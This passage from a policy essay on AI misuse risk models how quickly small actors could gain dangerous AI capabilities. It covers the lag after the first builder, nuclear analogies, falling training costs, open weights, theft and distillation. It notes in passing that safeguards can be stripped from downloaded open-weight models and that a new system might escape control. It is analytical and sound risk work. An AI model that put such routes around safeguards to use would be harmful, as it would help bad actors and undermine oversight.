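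The sceptic's evidence still counts, because it lowers the chances that the capability will arrive. Someone who thinks the laboratories' failure so far shows that the problem is very hard might halve those chances, which would halve the risk to 6.4 per cent with the short lag and 2 per cent with the long one. Cutting the chances to a tenth of their original value would reduce the risk to 1.3 and 0.4 per cent. With a short lag and this value of *Nq*, the risk is practically zero only if arrival within the horizon is practically impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that it has not happened yet.

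Over 30 years, the risk is 30 per cent with the short lag and 23 per cent with the long one. The difference that looked very large at 15 years has mostly gone by then, because a lag by itself delays the danger but does little to remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that putting guesses into a formula does not turn them into knowledge. The value of *Nq* is especially doubtful, because nobody has data on attempts with a system that does not exist. If *Nq* is 0.002, the 12.9 per cent becomes 1.4 per cent. The model's percentages are only as reliable as its inputs, but it is useful for locating a disagreement, since two people who argue about "the barrier" may agree about *L* and differ about *T*, or the reverse.

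The model also holds *N* and *q* fixed, though both would probably rise over the years as prices fall and techniques spread. It ignores catastrophes that the first builder causes by carelessness, which could happen without any lag. It treats the arrival date and the lag as unrelated, though a system that arrives early because somebody found an inexpensive method might also spread quickly.

The largest omission is defence. The first builder has the system for *L* years before small actors do, and could use that time to patch software or prepare vaccines. If it does, a long lag can prevent a catastrophe as well as postpone it. Suppose that, eight years after the first system appears, defenders become able to stop every attack. With a lag of eight years, the risk drops to zero over any period. With a lag of one year, small actors have seven years in which to attack, and the risk over 15 years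 is still 9.4 per cent.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also recommend adaptation, as a complement to efforts to control which AI systems are developed and how they spread, because such control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. But Toner warns that the buffer may be too short or the preparations too difficult, and she does not expect the approach to help much against AI systems that escape control.

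Defences also make forecasts hard to interpret. If a low estimate of AI risk assumes good defences, it is not a reason to skip building them. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection on that basis would be a mistake.

### Hard because unknown, hard because expensive

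How long followers lag behind the first system depends on why that system was hard to build. This is why it mattered in Bergal's scenario whether software or computing power was the bottleneck. A missing discovery can stop being an obstacle for everyone on the day it is published or leaked, but each follower still has to obtain a scarce material, so that barrier falls only as fast as the material's price.

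Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses a counterfactual history to illustrate the danger of relying on ignorance as a barrier. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", and soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

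Szilard would have had to keep the method secret, which would have been nearly impossible. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. Even if the government had banned nuclear physics, dismissed students would have wondered what it was hiding. Before long, any inventive science student could have worked out the method. Yet until the morning of Szilard's walk, a sceptic could have said correctly that even the richest state could not build an atomic bomb.

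The history of nuclear weapons includes something close to a controlled test of the difference between knowing how to build a bomb and having the material for it. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, before Pipkorn left. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country could become a nuclear power (National Security Archive, 2025).

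Dobson and Selden could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because they found implosion more interesting. By the end of 1966, after about three man-years of work, they had a final design. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. A veteran weapons designer later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as big as the Hiroshima explosion.

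By contrast, their report estimated that producing 50 kilograms of plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. It put the cost of building these at $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, and the cost of running them at $10 million a year, with several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still regards access to such material as the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

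Designing the bomb was harder than "three students designed a bomb" suggests. The physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and the designer who praised their work doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also had Livermore's computers for their calculations. Nobody built the bomb, so they never needed the practical skills that engineers learn from one another and cannot easily write down. Even so, their work cost far less than the reactor.

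They also knew that a bomb could work, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. Rivals of the first AGI builder would have the same advantage. Even if the builder kept every detail secret, they would know that AGI was possible, and its product would give them some idea of the kind of system to aim for. Investors who had refused to fund AGI because it was too risky might then fund an attempt to copy it.

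A capability may be expensive partly because nobody has found a cheaper way to achieve it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal in energy to a kiloton of explosive would cost on the order of $50,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive because every known way of making the fissile material is laborious, not because of the energy they contain. If someone found an easy way, most of the expense would disappear. Until someone finds a cheaper method, nobody can be sure how much of a capability's expense is due to missing knowledge.

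### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

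Whether a barrier to entry is high enough to be safe depends on how much damage one success would do. Bostrom compares two projects, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is a single small nuclear bomb, the great majority of cities might survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical of the related claim that technology is making small groups steadily more destructive. He has not seen a data series that shows this for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. By one index, a rifle and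 a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. Heavier weapons also need large support teams.

This is strong evidence against the kind of smooth decline in Yudkowsky's joke about falling IQ thresholds. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, because Hanson's series would stay flat until the year of a discovery like the glass-and-battery bomb. But a long run of draws without a black ball is some reason to think that black balls are rare, and anyone who expects the next one to be black needs to explain why it would be different. For AI, the usual explanation is that a sufficiently general system could speed up the search for every other kind of weapon. The toxic molecules and software exploits described earlier are some evidence for this.

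Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. People can imagine unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent and unlikely disasters that it would cause, and there may be no good way to weigh them against each other. This worry is persuasive here because the general remedy Bostrom considers includes surveillance close enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Such a system could do lasting damage to civilisation if the wrong people controlled it.

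Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. He describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, any of them might be able to start a blaze that consumed the surface. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. He also recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and assured people, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

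Leahy's story shows that an expert can be confidently wrong about something nobody has built. But people remember it because he was wrong, and they rarely tell stories about experts who correctly dismissed weapons that never worked. Nielsen accepts that no ordinary test could settle the hypothesis, since it covers every technology people might ever invent. He adds that vulnerability depends on a technology's surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. Like Hanson, he doubts the remedy, and thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes.

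Bostrom takes the sensible position that the truth of the hypothesis is an open question, but that nobody could reasonably be confident it is false. The hypothesis gives a good reason not to assume that something unknown is safe, but it includes no estimate of when a black ball will appear or whether AI will be one.

### What would be AI's plutonium?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. A frontier model needs a great many of them, and Bengio notes that governments might be able to control the supply because so few companies are involved in making them. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, deny that AI has any equivalent of enriched uranium. They argue that the core techniques are well known and that rivals, especially states, can match the leaders within months.

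The denial goes too far for anyone training a frontier model from scratch, who does need many scarce chips. It is much closer to the truth for people who can obtain a model someone else has trained. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a training run leaves the chips intact and produces a file that can serve everyone who obtains a copy. Bengio says that controls on chips cannot suffice unless laboratories also protect their code and weights, because running or adapting a finished model is cheap and does not need the latest hardware.

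The barrier created by chips also weakens over time, while the one created by plutonium has not. Toner argues that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls even as the cost of the best model rises. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on chips may therefore limit who can build the best models, but they cannot keep older abilities scarce for long.

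The barrier could also fall suddenly instead of gradually. Bengio mentions that someone might discover how to cut the computation needed for training by several orders of magnitude, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one such breakthrough could undo a policy that relied on keeping models scarce. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. A leak of model weights would lower the barrier just as suddenly for anyone with the hardware to run them, and it would require no discovery.

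For some catastrophes, the scarce resource might be something other than AI. A person with perfect advice on biological weapons would still need the germs, the equipment and the practical skill. The AI system would supply something like the three physicists' design, and how much that helps depends on how hard the remaining work is. A cyberattack needs much less material, so cheap access to a capable system would matter more.

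### Whether to wait for proof

There are good historical reasons to wait before restricting a technology. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the American government feared would help criminals. The government imposed export controls, proposed that products give it a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded, the loss would have been large and mostly unnoticed, because the businesses that relied on encryption would never have existed.

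They conclude that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it is based on harm that has not happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of government. The invented example above has the same difficulty, because it includes a 20 per cent chance that the dangerous system never arrives, in which case a burdensome restriction would have prevented nothing.

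Waiting also carries a risk, which depends on how long a response takes. Suppose governments act only once the first system exists, and need *R* years to put effective defences in place. If *R* is no greater than *L*, the lag before small actors have the system, the defences are ready in time, and waiting has done no harm as far as those actors are concerned. If *R* is greater, small actors have the system for *R* − *L* years before effective defences are in place. Governments can avoid that period only by starting at least *R* − *L* years before the first system appears, when the sceptic is still right that it does not exist.

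Judging by current trends, a dangerous capability would often spread faster than governments could respond. Open-weight models tend to trail the leading models by several months, and few treaties take shape that quickly. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Developers might delay the spread by withholding the weights of a truly catastrophic system, but a government that relies on this is trusting every developer that reaches that level, including ones that do not yet exist.

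Waiting also works only if people can step in between proof and disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the common view that such chances will come, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Misuse by small actors often has such a checkpoint, because the first builder can test its model before release and warn of what others will have after the lag. Anthropic used its test results on Mythos Preview in roughly this way when it gave defenders early access to the model.

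A careless builder may get no warning before an accident. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. A different group of scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom points out that it was lucky the error was in the yield calculation instead of that one. In both cases, scientists found out whether they were right by setting off a bomb. If a new AI system could escape control the first time someone ran it at full strength, waiting for proof of that capability would mean waiting until the accident happened.

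Waiting for proof before adopting a severe restriction is therefore reasonable when the danger would spread slowly, early failures would be small, and a later response would still work. These conditions hold for most technologies and may hold for many uses of AI. When the lag is shorter than the response, the case for acting early does not depend on believing that AGI is near. Much of *R* consists of drafting laws, training inspectors, and agreeing who may order what in an emergency, which a government can do in advance without banning any development.

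## What does it cost to build a leading system, and how fast does the cost fall?

How long others take to match the first system depends partly on money. Someone who cannot get a copy of a dangerous system has to train one, and may have to wait years until they can afford to.

### The bill today

Estimates of the cost of a frontier training run in 2026 range from a few hundred million dollars to about $1.5 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, puts this year's training programmes in the hundreds of millions and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a set of industry scenarios, starts from about $1.5 billion.

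Accounting probably explains some of the difference. A developer has to acquire all the chips before a run can start, but many estimates charge the run only for the share of the chips' working life it uses. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data on this basis and finds that the most expensive run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year, well below the 3.5-fold annual growth since 2020 that *Sovereign by necessity* takes from Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed, or the data may lack some of the most expensive recent runs because developers now disclose so little.

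The final training run is a small part of the cost of building a leading system. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. An older Epoch AI breakdown of the cost of developing a frontier model attributed 47 to 67 per cent to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and 2 to 6 per cent to energy.

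Energy is a small share of the cost, but a developer still needs a data centre with enough power to run the chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the $10 billion presumably went on serving customers, whose payments help to cover it.

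Many large companies and governments could find $1.5 billion once, but far fewer could pay for the data centres and for years of experiments that might lead nowhere. The group is growing, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Epoch's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but one company can account for several of them.

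Money alone is not enough to build a leading system. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its index of general ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's score does not cover Muse Wonder Full, which the company introduced at the same time. Epoch AI estimated in June that the combined capital spending of five technology giants, including Meta, was about to overtake the cash their businesses bring in. A shortage of money therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

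*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how much developers' skill matters by comparing the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, with the computation used to train them. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, differences in computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, however, some developers used computation up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

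A very large budget is nearly necessary at the frontier, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. A newcomer with a billion dollars could easily waste most of it, which supports the sceptics. The variation in efficiency also supports their opponents, because a skilled group below the frontier can manage with far less money than its rivals spend.

### Why the price falls

Pilz, Heim and Brown's simple model of how AI spreads has a formula behind it:

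*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the investment in dollars. Hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into computing operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance, *p*, such as a model's accuracy on a test. Both improve with time, so a dollar buys more operations and each operation yields more performance.

Suppose that a dollar now buys *h* times as many operations as it did in some starting year, and that better algorithms make each operation worth *a* of the old ones. If these improvements multiply, *i* dollars today achieve what *a* × *h* × *i* dollars would have achieved in the starting year. Anyone can then match the old performance with the old budget divided by *a* × *h*, which is the access effect. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets performance that would once have cost *a* × *h* times as much, which Pilz and colleagues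 call the performance effect.

Progress in hardware and algorithms makes existing results cheaper to reproduce, but it also lets leading laboratories achieve more with the same budget. If hardware becomes twice as good and algorithms five times as good, a result that used to cost $1 billion costs $100 million, and a laboratory that still spends $1 billion gets what would have cost $10 billion.

The leader's advantage shrinks only where performance has an upper limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can hardly improve them. Some dangerous uses may have a similar limit. Once a model can answer every question a poisoner needs answered, a better model is no more useful to them, though it might be very useful to the people trying to stop the attack.

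Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with the cost of training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. The cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year. Over that time, the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years (1.4-fold a year), and the computation needed for this task halved every nine months (2.5-fold a year). Together, these two changes would cut the cost 3.6-fold a year, which accounts for nearly all of the fall.

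The cost of training language models fell similarly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost at least $4.6 million to train at computer rental prices. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

If the price of a given performance falls by a factor of *g* every year, a system that first cost *C* comes within a budget of *B* after

*L* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This *L* is the lag from the small model of risk, for someone who has to train the system instead of copying it. Take a run that costs $1 billion and a group with $1 million. If the price halves every year, the group waits about 10 years. If it falls 4.2-fold a year, which is what a 1.4-fold gain from hardware and a threefold gain from algorithms give together, the wait is 4.8 years. At a factor of 10 it is 3 years.

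A company with $100 million would wait only 1.6 years at the middle rate. The barrier to followers therefore depends on their budget, and a poor follower can wait several years longer than a rich one.

The formula also shows that a more expensive frontier lengthens the wait. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that a frontier run will cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. If a dangerous ability first appeared in an $18 billion run, the group with $1 million would need 6.8 years to reach it at the 4.2-fold rate. In 2024, the defence analyst Paul Scharre projected that each new frontier would cost more to reach than the last, and that the price of matching it would then drop rapidly. Frontier costs have clearly kept rising since then. There is also good evidence that the price of matching a frontier falls,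 but people disagree widely about how fast.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that controls on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Assuming such a chip costs $2,000, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to that level in about 19 years if it halved yearly, 9 years at the 4.2-fold rate and 6 years at the tenfold rate.

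Such long extrapolations are not very reliable. There may be a minimum amount of computation below which no method works. Some researchers have tried to estimate it from the human brain, but nobody knows what it is. The formula also describes measured performance, which Pilz and colleagues distinguish from capabilities, meaning the practical problems a model can solve. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on an exam might still fail at the dangerous task.

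### Rival estimates of the speed

Algorithms are usually estimated to become three or four times more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain was fourfold a year, and a study of prices found a threefold gain. The agreement makes the figure more credible, but Epoch AI's estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages.

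Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which is meant to include those stages, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use and no benchmark stays informative for long. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

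The essay also discusses whether such a fast rate is plausible. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, its methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Better training data, including data written by a stronger model, probably account for much of the gain. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation.

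Distillation helps followers far more than leaders, because a leader has no better model to learn from. As a result, a leader's methods might improve threefold in a year while the cost of imitating last year's leader falls much faster.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how quickly the computation needed to match earlier models falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the post identifies the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least computation, and fits a line through them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. After allowing for other evidence, the author estimates a 20-fold annual fall, with an 80 per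 cent interval from 2 to 200.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba serve as a check. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, took about a tenth as much computation to train, and did better on tests. At that rate, the computation needed would fall 40-fold in a year, though this comparison uses two models that were both unusually efficient for their time.

One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because its estimates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. Removing both left the median at 16-fold and cut the average only to 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. The method still has other problems. Later models are more likely to have been trained for the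 test, and many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to running the model.

Running costs may not matter much to a bad actor. The author argues that they are small compared with the budgets of many such people, and cites a study in which models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. The reader thought the costs would matter for harder tasks. The two disagreed about method but made similar forecasts. The author predicted that the computation needed to train a model as good as one DeepSeek released in September 2025 would fall 20-fold within a year, and the reader predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

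The measured rate of decline also depends heavily on which models are included. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the computation needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Some small developers may have found more efficient training methods. Others may have copied a larger model or trained for the exam, and a model that scores well for those reasons may be much less useful for anything else. A decline of 3-fold a year is probably too low for a follower who can learn from a leader's model, but 60-fold a year looks too high as a general rule.

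### Who already knows how?

A follower also needs to know how to use the chips, and there is a good argument that many people already know most of this. AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and well-informed researchers expected several recent ones years in advance, including models that write out their reasoning and models that act as agents.

Experts can make a similar list for abilities that are still missing. For example, to keep a model working sensibly for months, a developer might have it summarise its own history, give it notes that it can search and revise, or periodically train it on its own experience. Nobody knows which combination will succeed. But if one group finds it by trying the obvious candidates, others could do the same.

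Followers could probably build on existing work. Theft, leaks and the deliberate release of weights or training code are likely to speed them up the most, probably followed by distillation through paid access to a leader's model. Cheaper computing and the growing supply of data from sensors, robots and recorded work also help. Followers can learn the remaining details from papers, conference gossip and experts who change jobs. On this view, engineers around the world trail the leaders mainly because they lack money for chips or have not yet decided to try.

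OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs, and much of that went to finding out which ideas worked. A competitor that only shares the leaders' general expectations would still have to pay for that work, but one that learns which methods succeeded can skip much of it. Epoch AI therefore suggests that a competitor could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost.

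There is little evidence on whether followers can actually skip the experiments. If they can, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. Epoch AI checked this using documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs, but Z.ai did not. The broad plan for building advanced AI is therefore probably common knowledge, but the details that save money are much less widely known.

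### Bigger budgets, better bargains

Small developers may also gain less from new algorithms than large ones do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who looked only at the largest models would then overestimate how much the design helps small developers.

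An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this gain by removing modern improvements one at a time from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates from other research still left the total under a hundredfold.

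They then trained models of different sizes using two designs: the transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the large models of 2023 gave a total gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and from one change in how developers balance a model's size against its training data. For very small models, algorithms might have improved by only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would give for hardware.

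Other work on small models supports this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at 10¹⁸ operations doubled about every 13 months rather than every 8. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimates the gain from published knowledge alone, without distillation or the later stages of training.

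But these experiments used far less computation than a modest budget can buy. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. If hardware price-performance has doubled every two years since then, $1 million now buys about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 50,000 times as many as Patel and Han's largest runs used, and well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found their 3,400-fold gain. The effect they describe should therefore hold back a hobbyist with a few thousand dollars much more than ten skilled people with $1 million.

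The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues tested transformers with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern model, and got their largest figures by extrapolating far beyond their data. Epoch AI raised this objection to an earlier version of the work. Patel and Han add that carefully selecting data may help large models less than small ones, which would work against the effect.

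Scale also affects who finds new methods. If an improvement's benefit appears only in large training runs, someone who can afford only small ones may test it and discard it. This raises the barrier for the first builder, while a follower who hears that the method works at scale doesn't have to discover it.

### When chips do not get cheaper

The calculations so far assume that hardware price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year. That pace may not hold, because every large laboratory wants the same chips and the memory inside them has become scarce. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory made up 63 per cent of an AI chip's component cost by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that the price of a computing operation will fall by only 10 per cent a year in the scenario where the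 shortage continues.

The table gives the time for a $1 billion run to fall to $1 million, at several rates of progress in algorithms and data.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year | Price of computing falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's small models) | 7.1 years | 9.2 years |
| 3-fold (the usual estimate for pretraining) | 4.8 years | 5.7 years |
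| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess for all training) | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's estimate for catching up) | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

A lasting shortage would delay the followers by about two years in the top row and about two months in the bottom row, so expensive chips are a serious obstacle only if software improves slowly. They also matter less to someone who starts from a released model. In the same scenarios, the cost of reaching the *previous* frontier from a released model falls from tens of millions of dollars towards single-digit millions.

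It is harder to say whether the leaders stay ahead in ways that matter. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same authors on "meek" models, whose developers spend a constant amount while the leaders' spending grows exponentially. On some common measures, such as tests whose scores level off near the top, meek models eventually converge with the frontier because each further increase in computation brings the leaders a smaller improvement. There is no reason to expect convergence on tasks without a ceiling, such as running a longer and more complicated operation or beating another AI system. A cheap model could therefore catch up in the knowledge needed for an attack and still lose to the defenders' best model in a contest over a computer network.

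### A faster frontier

Since early 2026 there have been signs that pretraining itself is improving much faster. A model's loss measures its errors in predicting text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

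Some of the contrast arises because loss fell slowly in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

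The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research and a stock of underused computing power took effect together. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly a delayed catch-up and should flatten out. This explanation fits the timing well, though it is one person's reconstruction from public remarks.

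For companies trying to catch up, why OpenAI's loss fell matters more than how fast it fell. If OpenAI used more computing power, the cost of reaching a given performance may not have fallen at all. If it used better methods or data, OpenAI benefits first, and everyone else's costs will drop when the methods leak or a rival rediscovers them. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If that raised *g* to 100 and the methods leaked, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to $1 million in 18 months.

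## Can a bad actor get a capable system without building it?

At the rates estimated above, a group with $1 million would wait between two and nine years before it could afford to train a system that first cost $1 billion to train. It could skip most of that wait by getting the system from someone who had already trained it. It might download published weights, train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, steal the weights, or use the model through the developer's own service.

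### Downloading a published model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and many such models are available. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights. Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December. But a small group that relies on downloads needs companies that can pay for training to keep publishing their models. One such company, Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026.

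A bad actor who uses an open-weight model also has to accept that it lags behind the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suit a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit someone with three to ten years of experience, and 8 need an expert. At every level of difficulty, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier.

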